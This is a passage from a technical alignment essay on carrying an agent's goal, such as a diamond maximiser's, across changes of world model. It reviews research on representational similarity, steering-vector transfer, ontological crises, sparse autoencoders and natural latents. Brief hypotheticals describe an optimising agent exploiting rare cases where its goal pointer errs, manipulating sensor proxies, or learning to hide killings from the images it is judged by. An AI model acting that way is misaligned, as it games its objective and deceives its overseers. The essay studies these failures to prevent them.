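the readout weights w become A⁻ᵀw. A push v becomes Av. Take a world with three units of diamond and four of graphite, whose old code is (3, 4) and whose new code, the two coordinates being z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂, is (7, 11). The diamond readout (1, 0) becomes (2, −1), which gives 2 × 7 − 11 = 3, as it should. The diamond push (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). If someone converted the push with the readout's rule, they would add (2, −1) to the new code and get (9, 10). That is the code of a world with eight units of diamond and one of graphite, when they wanted four of each.

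This takes as many varied photographs as the original readout took labels. If we need only the readout, we can skip estimating A and regress the old readings wᵀẑ directly on ẑ′. With either method, moving the goal to a new model under linear ambiguity requires no new human labels.

As with labels, the procedure can fail if the photographs don't vary enough, for example if none of them shows moissanite. Unlabelled photographs are easy to collect, so we can add some of moissanite, but an agent that searches for high readings may create situations that nobody has photographed.

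A nonlinear relation can also look linear on ordinary inputs. Suppose the new code stores the amount of diamond, z₁, as z₁ + 0.01z₁². On photographs with up to 10 units of diamond, the best linear readout is off by at most about 0.2 units. In a world with 1,000 units, the same readout gives about 10,000.

Finally, one model may have a latent that the other lacks. If the old model doesn't distinguish diamond from moissanite, its pointer reads the total of the two. If the new model does distinguish them, it will have a readout that reproduces this total exactly, so the regression will fit perfectly and copy the mistake. If the new model stores only total carbon, no readout can recover diamond. The regression will then leave errors, which at least show that something is missing.

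### Nearly equal predictions can hide different codes

For next-token predictors, the linear relation follows from a theorem about models with exactly equal predictions, and no two trained models have those. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that nearly equal predictions, meaning those with a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, don't guarantee similar representations. KL divergence is the log of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, averaged over answers drawn from the first model.

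Their construction gives every answer an unembedding of the same length ρ but a different direction, and places each input's embedding closest in angle to the unembedding of the correct answer. A second model has the same directions but assigns them to the answers in a different order, and each cluster of embeddings moves with its answer. In the four-mineral example below, each photograph's embedding is the vector shown for its mineral, and the mineral's unembedding is ρ times that vector.

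| Mineral | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Moissanite | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Graphite | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Quartz | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

With ρ = 10, both models give the correct mineral a probability of 99.99 per cent, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005. But no linear map connects their embeddings. A linear map that keeps diamond at (1, 0) must also keep graphite at the opposite point, (−1, 0), but the second model has moissanite there.

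The models differ only in the probabilities they assign to unlikely answers. For a photograph of a diamond, the first model assigns moissanite about 22,000 times the probability of graphite, and the second does the reverse. This difference has little effect on the KL divergence because both answers have probabilities below 0.005 per cent.

Because of this disagreement, a pointer that singles out diamond in the first model can fail to do so in the second. In the first model, the readout (1, 0) gives 1 for diamond, 0 for moissanite and quartz, and −1 for graphite. If we regress these readings on the second model's embeddings, with equal numbers of each mineral, the best weights are (0.5, −0.5). The new readout gives quartz the same value as diamond.

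As ρ grows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but the embeddings do not change. In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18, and the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the embeddings, which would be 1 for a linear relation, stayed at about 0.001. So when each input has a single correct label, two models can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have representations that are far from linearly related.

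Pointers built from output tokens have a related weakness. If one model gives "no" a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their predictions are almost identical, but the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are 13.8 in the first and 20.7 in the second. An agent that maximises the log-odds seeks out these extreme cases.

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues compared log-probabilities instead, using what they call the log-likelihood variance distance. For each label y, its main term is the standard deviation, across inputs x, of

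log p(y | x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y | x)/ψ′(y),

where ψ(y) is the standard deviation of the log-odds of y over a reference label. The distance takes the largest of these values, along with similar terms that compare inputs instead of labels. If it is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the length of the embedding. Dissimilarity here is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when there is no linear relation at all, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). That is 0.25 for an embedding of two numbers but only 0.00065 for one of 768.

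They looked for the effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings. In one run, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two runs had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. Equally good models can therefore differ, but these two didn't make nearly equal predictions, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Squeezing ten classes into two dimensions also forces them into a ring, which makes a shuffled order more likely than in an embedding with more dimensions.

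In a more encouraging experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 small networks at each of five widths to classify points in a plane by angle. The wider networks' predictions were closer to each other under the new distance, and their representations were more similar. This fits the trend Roeder and colleagues found with wider hidden layers.

### Matching scores instead of probabilities

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. Let u(x) be the list of scores, or logits, that a model gives to all answers before the softmax, shifted so that they average zero. The squared logit distance between two models is

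d² = E‖u(x) − u′(x)‖².

In the mineral example, the KL divergence is 0.0005 but d² is 200, so the logit distance exposes the disagreement.

They proved that d² is always at least twice the KL divergence. A bound in the other direction needs every probability in both models to be at least some τ below 1/3, in which case

d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Real models give many tokens far smaller probabilities, which makes the factor even larger. The dependence on 1/τ can't be improved by more than logarithmic terms, so a better proof would not make KL divergence a useful guarantee.

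A small logit distance does guarantee similar representations. For embeddings of m numbers,

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ),

where μ is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the first model's logits. If some direction of the embedding barely changes the logits, μ is small and the guarantee is weak.

Another of their theorems applies directly to pointers. Suppose a linear readout followed by a softmax can read a concept with several possible values, such as the type of mineral, from the old embedding. We can write the readout weights as combinations of the unembeddings, with coefficients in a matrix K. Some linear readout of the new embedding then reproduces the concept's probabilities with an average KL divergence of at most ½‖K‖²d², where ‖K‖ is the largest factor by which K can stretch a vector. ‖K‖ can be 1 if the concept is the choice between two output tokens, but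 it may be 10 if the readout depends on small differences between unembeddings, which makes the bound a hundred times weaker.

This is close to what a designer would want when replacing a model, but it is an average over the data distribution, so it allows large errors in rare situations. An agent that optimises the pointer may make those situations common.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the idea in distillation, where a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network. Some students minimised KL divergence, and others minimised differences between logits.

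| Data set | What the student minimised | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 labels | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.580 |
| Synthetic, 7 labels | Squared logit distance | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit distance | 0.493 | 0.763 |

A third test used bird images with annotated attributes such as crest colour. The teacher's embedding encoded the attributes linearly. Students trained with KL divergence classified the species well, but linear readouts of their embeddings recovered the attributes only slightly better than chance. Students trained to minimise absolute differences between logits had an attribute accuracy 17 percentage points below the teacher's.

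These results don't fully isolate the effect of the loss, because slow training may explain part of the gap. On the synthetic and bird data, the students trained to match logits ended with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, so the KL students were some way from their own optimum. For developers who plan to move a pointer, training the new model to match the old one's logits still seems sensible, though it also preserves the old model's mistakes.

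### A rotation between language and vision models

Most developers don't train their models to match someone else's logits, so the similarity between independently trained models also matters. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested that similarity by transferring steering vectors from one model to another.

They compute a vector for each word at a chosen layer. If u is the word's unembedding and J is the average derivative of the final layer's state with respect to the chosen layer, the vector is

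v = Jᵀu.

A small change along v at that layer raises the word's score more, on average, than any other change of the same length. They fit a rotation (reflections allowed) that aligns these vectors in two models for one set of words, then use it to map the vector of a word outside that set from one model to the other. For comparison, they also use ridge regression to fit an unrestricted linear map.

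| Transfer | Measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiving model's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between language models, late layers | Correlation with the side effects of the receiver's own vector | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 by definition |
| Language model to SDXL, an image generator | Images that show the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to image classifier | Rise in the class's relative score | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
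| Image classifier to language model | Rise in the word's relative score | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

The rotation recovers 92 per cent of the best linear map's effect between language models and 84 to 85 per cent between language models and image classifiers. The classifiers had never trained on text, so paired captions can't explain this agreement. For SDXL, the rotation recovers 83 per cent, or 81 per cent on a larger set of objects. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, named the new object in 87 per cent of tests with the rotation and 84 per cent with the linear map, each at its own best strength. At the linear map's best strength, the rotation succeeded less often than the linear map, in 72 per cent of tests compared with 85 per cent.

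These percentages compare two maps with each other, and both maps can perform poorly. Between language models and image classifiers, the rotation achieves only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiver's own vector, and the linear map only 23 to 27 per cent. Closely related classes share about two-thirds of the rise in a classifier's score, so a transferred push towards diamond might mostly be a push towards gemstones in general.

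Theory didn't predict that a rotation would do so well. Murphy and Brostow point out that the theorems for models trained with cross-entropy allow any invertible linear map, though they also show that normalisation fixes the angles within a single model. Many networks rescale each internal state to a standard length before the next layer uses it. Suppose that length is 1 and we double the first coordinate of every state. The rescaled versions of (1, 0) and (0, 1) don't change, so a linear correction in the next layer would have to leave both unchanged, and therefore every other vector too. But the rescaled version of (1, 1) moves from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.89, 0.45), so the next layer can't undo the stretch as it can a rotation.

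This partly answers the complaint by Yao and colleagues that angles inside a network are arbitrary. It applies to states that the network normalises, but not to the queries and keys of ordinary attention. It also doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow prove that a rotation relates two sets of word vectors exactly when the vectors' relative lengths and the side effects they predict agree, so the remaining question is why those should agree. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that models trained on different views of one world recover the same relations among concepts. This is a version of what Huh and colleagues called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024.

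Much of the linear map's advantage over a rotation comes from correcting unequal scales. When Murphy and Brostow whitened each model's vectors with that model's own covariance before fitting the rotation, the late-layer correlation between language models rose from 0.72 to 0.77, close to the linear map's 0.78.

The agreement also has limits. When read through a linear classifier, vision encoders trained without labels, such as DINOv2, did not align with language models in this way. They did worse than the same encoders with randomly reset layers. The method needs outputs with shared names, because someone has to know that "elephant" in one model corresponds to "elephant" in the other.

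Murphy and Brostow came closer to transferring a goal. They took vectors for seven behavioural traits from chat models and carried them to other models with a rotation of activations fitted only on single words. Every trait that Murphy and Brostow could test moved in the right direction, with an average of 57 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. That is impressive for a map fitted without examples of behaviour, but it is far less precise than the maximiser in the purchase example needed.

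### Translation without matched examples

We can't match the codes of two models by input if the old model is gone and only its codes remain, with no record of the inputs that produced them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate between two embedding models from a million vectors of each, computed from different texts.

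It trains a translator to meet several requirements at once. Translated vectors should have the same distribution as real vectors from the other model, and a vector translated there and back should return to its starting point. Translation should also preserve the inner products between pairs of vectors.

For 82 to 100 per cent of texts like those used in training, depending on the pair of models, the translated vector was closer to the correct text's vector than to any of the other 8,191 in the batch. When the two models were built on different base networks, a standard matching algorithm succeeded for almost no texts, even though it had the full list of candidates.

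Vectors can point in roughly the right direction without identifying the right text. For one pair, GTE to GTR, vec2vec reached an average cosine similarity of 0.75 with the correct vector and found the right text 91 per cent of the time. The matching algorithm reached 0.70 but almost never found the right text.

Jha and colleagues read their results as strong evidence for a shared structure that a translator can learn without paired examples. But the method is fragile. Accuracy fell to 1 per cent when they used 10,000 vectors from the GTE model instead of a million, though it was 81 per cent with 50,000. Removing any one of the main training requirements they tested reduced accuracy to about zero. Training was also unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result. Accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 per cent on medical records, and from 0 to 72 per cent for translations to or from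 CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

Whether shared structure can determine the map between two models depends on the symmetries of that structure. Take two ideal LeJEPA encoders, whose codes both have a standard Gaussian distribution. Any rotation between them gives the right distribution, returns every vector to itself after a round trip and preserves inner products. Wrong rotations meet these requirements as well as the correct one does, so vec2vec would have no way to find the correct one. The text embeddings in the vec2vec experiments must have been irregular enough to rule out most wrong maps. A developer who can still run both models should match them on shared inputs, because that doesn't depend on such irregularity.

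### Translating a utility function between ontologies

The problem of moving a goal to a new world model predates these experiments. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology, and says the agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its utility function is undefined. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, but he rejects this because designers care about the environment, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent could manipulate.

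De Blanc considers ontologies with finitely many hidden states. Each action determines the probabilities of moving between states, and each state determines the probabilities of sensor readings. To transfer a utility function U from the old states to the new ones, we look for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old ones. The new utility function, U∘φ, assigns each new state the average of U over its distribution.

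The map φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if they have nearly the same structure, φ should be close to a one-to-one match.

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map back from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Let T₀ and T₁ be the transition probabilities for an action in the old and new models, and E₀ and E₁ the probabilities of sensor readings. The two maps should make the following as accurate as possible for every action, as measured by KL divergence:

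φ⁻¹T₀φ ≈ T₁ and φT₁φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀,

E₀φ ≈ E₁ and E₁φ⁻¹ ≈ E₀.

The approximation φ⁻¹T₀φ ≈ T₁ means that we can predict an action's result in the new model by translating the state into the old model, predicting there and translating back.

He tested this on an agent whose model is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search from random starting points found several local optima. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square was split almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives utility 1 to the right end and 0 to every other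 square, as we would hope.

If the goal had been to stand on the second square, the same map would have given utility 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one. The 0.5 value is a reasonable compromise, but it comes from fitting the models' predictions, not from anything the designers said about middle squares.

de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is too slow for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and he leaves continuous models to later work. Learned codes with thousands of coordinates are therefore well out of its reach.

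Unlike a linear map between codes, φ can connect models with different numbers of states, and it uses the results of actions as well as single observations. If a magnifying glass reveals doubled facet edges in moissanite but not in diamond, an ontology that predicts this difference lets φ match each mineral correctly. If no action or sensor reading distinguishes the two minerals, swapping them leaves every prediction the same, and the method can't determine which one should be assigned the utility of diamond.

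The method also can't add a distinction that was missing from the old goal. Suppose the old ontology has one state for any clear stone that conducts heat well, with utility 1, and the new one has separate states for diamond and moissanite. The best φ will probably map both to the old state, so both get utility 1. This translates the old utility function faithfully, but an agent using it would make moissanite whenever that took fewer resources than making diamond.

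## What if the concept is not one of the recovered variables?

A world model can contain everything needed to work out the amount of diamond without having a variable for it. The diamond maximizer's goal is to produce carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the amount of diamond depends on the types and positions of many atoms. If those types and positions are the latents, component-wise recovery provides the inputs for computing the amount of diamond, but no coordinate equals that amount, so writing diamond as z₁ leaves out the function that computes it from the latents.

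### Sums, distances and products

Without a diamond coordinate, the harm that an ambiguity does depends on the formula connecting the concept to the latents.

The concept may be a combination of latents, such as total carbon, z₁ + z₂. After any linear map, a weighted sum of the latents is still a weighted sum of the coordinates, so finding it takes no more labels than finding a single latent. If the code instead gives each latent its own coordinate on an unknown scale, such as (z₁³, z₂³), adding the coordinates can rank worlds incorrectly. The world (3, 4) contains 7 units of carbon and the world (5, 1) contains 6, but the coordinates add up to 91 for the first and 126 for the second. Someone has to calibrate both scales before adding.

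Bonds raise the same problem, because testing for a bond means subtracting one atom's position from another's. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. If a code cubes each position along a line, two atoms with that spacing have codes 0.52 apart at positions 1 and 1.15, but 45.7 apart at positions 10 and 10.15. Under a linear ambiguity, the difference between two positions is another weighted sum of the codes.

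A concept that is a product of latents is easier to specify when the latents are recovered as separate coordinates. Suppose the latents are bond strengths, and an atom counts as diamond to the extent that z₁z₂z₃z₄ is large. With 4,096 latents and a permutation ambiguity, there are about 12 trillion sets of four coordinates, so choosing one takes about 43 bits. Under a linear ambiguity, each of the four factors is a weighted sum of all the coordinates, so there are 16,384 weights to find.

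Some ambiguity also stops mattering. For example, swapping two carbon atoms leaves the amount of diamond unchanged, so a rule for counting diamond doesn't have to tell individual carbon atoms apart. But the rule does depend on which three position coordinates belong to the same atom, and an unknown permutation of all the coordinates hides that grouping.

### Recovering only the concepts we want

We could also try to recover only the concepts we want instead of every latent. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach and defines a concept as a linear function of the latents. An observation is x = f(z), where f is one-to-one and differentiable but otherwise arbitrary. A concept is a matrix A, and an observation has the concept with value b if Az = b. A one-dimensional concept, called an atom, is a single vector a, with the value aᵀz. "Small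 dark red object", for example, combines an atom for redness with an atom for size.

The extra information comes from filtering the data. Suppose someone sorts a large collection of photographs and keeps those that seem to show about b units of diamond. If the sorter's estimate is aᵀz plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², the latents of the chosen photographs have the density

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(aᵀz − b)²/2σ²),

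where p is the density for the whole collection. With one set of photographs chosen for five units and another for two, the log of the ratio between the densities is

log [p₅(z)/p₂(z)] = 3aᵀz/σ² + constant.

Both p(z) and the squared term have cancelled. Any other model of this kind that fits the two sets must give each photograph the same ratio as this model does, so aᵀz is determined up to scale and shift. This holds for any p, so diamond and graphite can be correlated, which LeJEPA's theorem doesn't allow.

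For n linearly independent atoms, Rajendran and colleagues prove that n + 2 data sets are typically enough to recover each atom's value up to order, scale and shift. One is the unfiltered collection, and the other n + 1 are filtered. Two conditions ensure that the filters are varied enough:

1. The filters for different atoms must vary independently across the data sets, and some combination of the log ratios must cancel every squared term while keeping every linear one. (Subtracting the two ratios did this above.)
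2. For every ordered pair of atoms, some data set must be filtered by the first and not by the second.

Nobody has to record which atoms were used to filter each data set. With 1,000 latents and five wanted concepts, seven data sets are enough. Rajendran and colleagues say that recovering all the latents would require about 1,000 data sets.

The assumption that concepts are linear in the latents rarely excludes a single smoothly varying concept, because f can be almost any function. We can usually choose latents so that the concept is itself a coordinate, however complicated its formula in terms of atoms. The assumption is more restrictive when we want several concepts that are functions of one another. For example, the total value of diamond is its amount times its price per unit, so these three concepts can't all be linear in the same latents if the latents have a density over the whole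 space, as the theorem requires.

The sorter must also be able to recognise the concept, which is a harder requirement to meet. If the sorter accepts moissanite as diamond, aᵀz will be the total of diamond and moissanite. The theorem also supplies only readouts. An agent could use them to rank worlds by diamond and average over gambles correctly, but it wouldn't know how to move the code so that diamond changes and all the other latents stay fixed. Most of those latents remain unidentified.

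In simulations, Rajendran and colleagues trained a network to tell each filtered data set from the unfiltered one, using a final layer with the same form as the log ratio. The recovered values explained 94 to 99 per cent of the variance in the true ones, and the average correlation between matched concepts was 0.86 to 0.98. The simulations confirm the theorem, but the largest case had only four concepts and eight latents, so they don't test it where it would help most, with a few concepts among a thousand latents.

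In their second experiment, they tried to make LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, more truthful by adding vectors to its activations. They measured truthfulness by multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly.

| What they added | Accuracy | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.7% | 0 |
| A random direction | 25.8% | 0.02 |
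| The weights of a probe for truth | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| The average difference between true and false answers | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Their steering matrices, which weight the differences by similarity to the question | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The gain over the plain average is only 0.7 points, and it disturbs the model's other predictions more. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, since it assumes that LLaMA represents truth linearly. Rajendran and colleagues' explanation for the plain average is also doubtful. They argue that with varied pairs of answers, the average difference becomes parallel to a. But a is used to read the concept from the representation, while the average difference is added to the representation to change it, and under a linear ambiguity the two needn't be parallel.

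### Giving a coordinate a human name

Sorting photographs by diamond requires a person who has the concept. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) includes this person in its mathematical model. Factors in the world generate an observation, which a machine encodes in one set of variables and the person describes in another. The person's concepts needn't be among the generating factors. For example, most people judge an apple's ripeness by its redness and know nothing about the biological processes that ripen it.

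The machine's variables are aligned with the person's concepts if the person can transfer names from one to the other. We can picture a set of knobs, one for each concept, and a display of the machine's variables. The person turns the "diamond" knob and watches what moves. For this to work, each machine variable must have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(one concept, independent noise),

and must meet two requirements. It must not change when the other concepts change, and on average it must always rise or always fall as its own concept increases.

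The first requirement is equivalent to disentanglement, which Marconato and colleagues show is not enough for alignment. A variable could depend on diamond alone and still be 8, 2 and 5 for one, two and three units of diamond, so someone who saw it drop from 8 to 2 would have trouble guessing what it measured. The second requirement excludes this scrambling but allows the square-root scale that made an agent too cautious about gambles. Alignment is therefore enough for naming a variable and for ranking certain outcomes by it, but not for maximising an expected amount.

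A concept may also need several variables, such as the two coordinates of a position. Marconato and colleagues extend the definition to blocks of variables, which may mix within a block but not across blocks. The person must still be able to anticipate the result of the mixing, which may be easier for some people than for others. For example, an engineer may find polar coordinates easier to follow than someone else would.

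Training on labels for every wanted concept doesn't guarantee alignment, because other information can leak into the learned variables. In one example, a network learns the shape and size of a small figure that is always in the centre of the image. When the figure later appears near the edges, the learned shape and size alone can be used to predict better than chance whether it is closer to the top right or the bottom left, so the two variables must carry information about position. Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the average log-likelihood of the best possible prediction improves when it uses variables that should be irrelevant.

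They prove that aligned variables have no leakage. They also claim that zero measured leakage means the variables contain no information about the extraneous factors, but this applies an inequality from information theory in the wrong direction. For example, if a shape variable encodes horizontal position but the test label depends only on vertical position, the measured leakage is zero. Similarly, checking a diamond coordinate for leakage about graphite does not show whether it contains information about moissanite.

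A planner can make mistakes even with aligned variables if its causal model is wrong. In another of their examples, a person knows that heating a piece of metal changes its colour. The machine has aligned variables for temperature and colour but no causal link between them, so when it simulates heating the metal, it predicts no change in colour. A planner that didn't know that strong heat turns diamond into graphite could read the amount of each correctly and still ruin a vault of diamond by heating it.

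Marconato and colleagues say that alignment can be approximate, since people communicate well without agreeing exactly on what words mean. That is reasonable for explanations, but small errors matter more when an agent maximises. In the purchase example, a pointer that explained 99 per cent of the variance in diamond still led the agent to buy only graphite.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same concepts every time?

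So far, each recovered code has had at most one coordinate per latent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have many more coordinates than that. It approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary with more features than the vector has dimensions. Such a dictionary could include separate directions for carbon, gems and diamond, so a concept made of other concepts might get its own entry. For a goal to rely on that entry, the entry should not depend on arbitrary choices in training.

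In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. Each SAE had 32,768 features. They found the best one-to-one matching between the two sets of features, and counted a feature as shared if its input and output weights both matched those of the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features met this standard. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. When they compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

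The unshared features weren't all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict when the feature was active. Its nearest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and for SAEs that used more features at once, and it increased with longer training.

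The size of the dictionary also changes what counts as one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared SAEs with different dictionary sizes on GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768. Adding these features to the smaller SAE mostly improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. The matched features were often finer versions or combinations of the smaller SAE's features.

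Combinations arise because SAE training rewards sparsity. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one can have nine features, one for each pair, and describe the blue square with one. Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 features, used about four for each direction and explained 55 per cent of the variance. It split the direction for Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

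If the goal concerns diamonds, a small dictionary may have only a "gem" feature, while a large one may have features for "diamond ring" and "diamond drill bit" but none for diamonds in general. An agent whose goal pointed to the ring feature would ignore drill bits.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured which features recur across 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. They call a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs contain a direction whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5 per cent do. They also compared several kinds of SAE with 16,384 features each.

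| Kind of SAE | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps a fixed number of features) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, partly because the dictionary is smaller and features are matched only by their output weights. With more training, the unstable share of the TopK features fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent. Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features.

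The directions of the unstable features differed from run to run, but the subspace of activation space they occupied in one run closely matched the subspace in the others. Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to show how this can happen. They made 80 random directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more that all lay in one plane, then generated data by adding eight directions at a time. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but a direction within it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

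This fits the condition in Squires and Ravikumar's theorem that if up to s concepts can be active at once, any 2s of their directions must be linearly independent. Sixteen random directions in 32 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, but three directions in a plane never are. So concepts whose directions have enough dimensions can be recovered uniquely, while those crowded into a small subspace can be recovered only up to a mixture. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

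Stability doesn't show that a feature is accurate enough to maximise. Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so two SAEs can share a "diamond" feature even though maximising one SAE's version would lead to buying graphite and maximising the other's would not. A convincing description doesn't show that a feature is accurate enough either. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well.

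### The pointers problem

The concept may also exist only in a person's model of the world, a case Wentworth describes in *The Pointers Problem*. He models a person as an agent that maximises expected utility using a causal model, and the agent never observes most of the variables in that model. Its utility function takes these unobserved variables as inputs. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see, rather than about the light reaching their eyes. They also care about how things really are. For example, someone who hopes that a missing friend is happy wants this to be true even if no news ever arrives.

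Such latents may not correspond to anything outside the person's model. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help. The pointers problem is to say which variables, if any, in the world or in another agent's model correspond to the latents in a person's model.

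Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and learns from how they rank those worlds. The person ranks a world low if its pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but not if the pictures leave the killings out. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Ranking the AI's actions instead would require people to predict the results, which they often can't do.

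Wentworth argues that designers can't avoid this problem by choosing a better model. If the AI uses the person's model, it makes bad predictions wherever that model is wrong. If it uses its own, that model may lack the variables that the person's utility function takes as inputs.

Structural identifiability theorems assume that the latents generated the data, so they can't be used to locate a variable that exists only in someone's head. But many concepts survive a change of theory. People valued diamonds long before chemists showed in the 1790s that diamonds are made of carbon, and afterward people still called nearly the same stones diamonds.

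### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another agent's model. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent Λ must satisfy mediation, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

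She has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that we can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent with both properties is called natural, and the standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from either of two distant portions of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one portion gives no further information about the other.

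The proof is short in the exact case. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well.

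If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, only Alice's concept has to be natural, and Bob can use any latent that satisfies mediation. This partly answers the pointers problem. It also explains why ghosts are a hard case. If no observation reveals whether a ghost is happy, the ghost's happiness fails redundancy, and nothing guarantees that Bob's model contains it.

A stone's mineral type looks like a natural latent. Laboratory tests on either of two chips from the same stone would identify the mineral, and once we know it, the remaining details of the chips may be nearly independent. The total amount of diamond in the world does not look like a natural latent, because one mine reveals little about the total. The natural latent would therefore supply the meaning of "diamond", but the goal would still have to specify how to add up the amounts of it.

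Two natural latents over the same observations are also guaranteed to be functions of each other, but these functions can be any relabelling. One agent might store 20, 21 and 22 degrees as 7, −300 and 12, which violates Marconato and colleagues' requirement that a variable always rise or always fall as the concept it represents increases. Working out the relabelling still requires shared examples.

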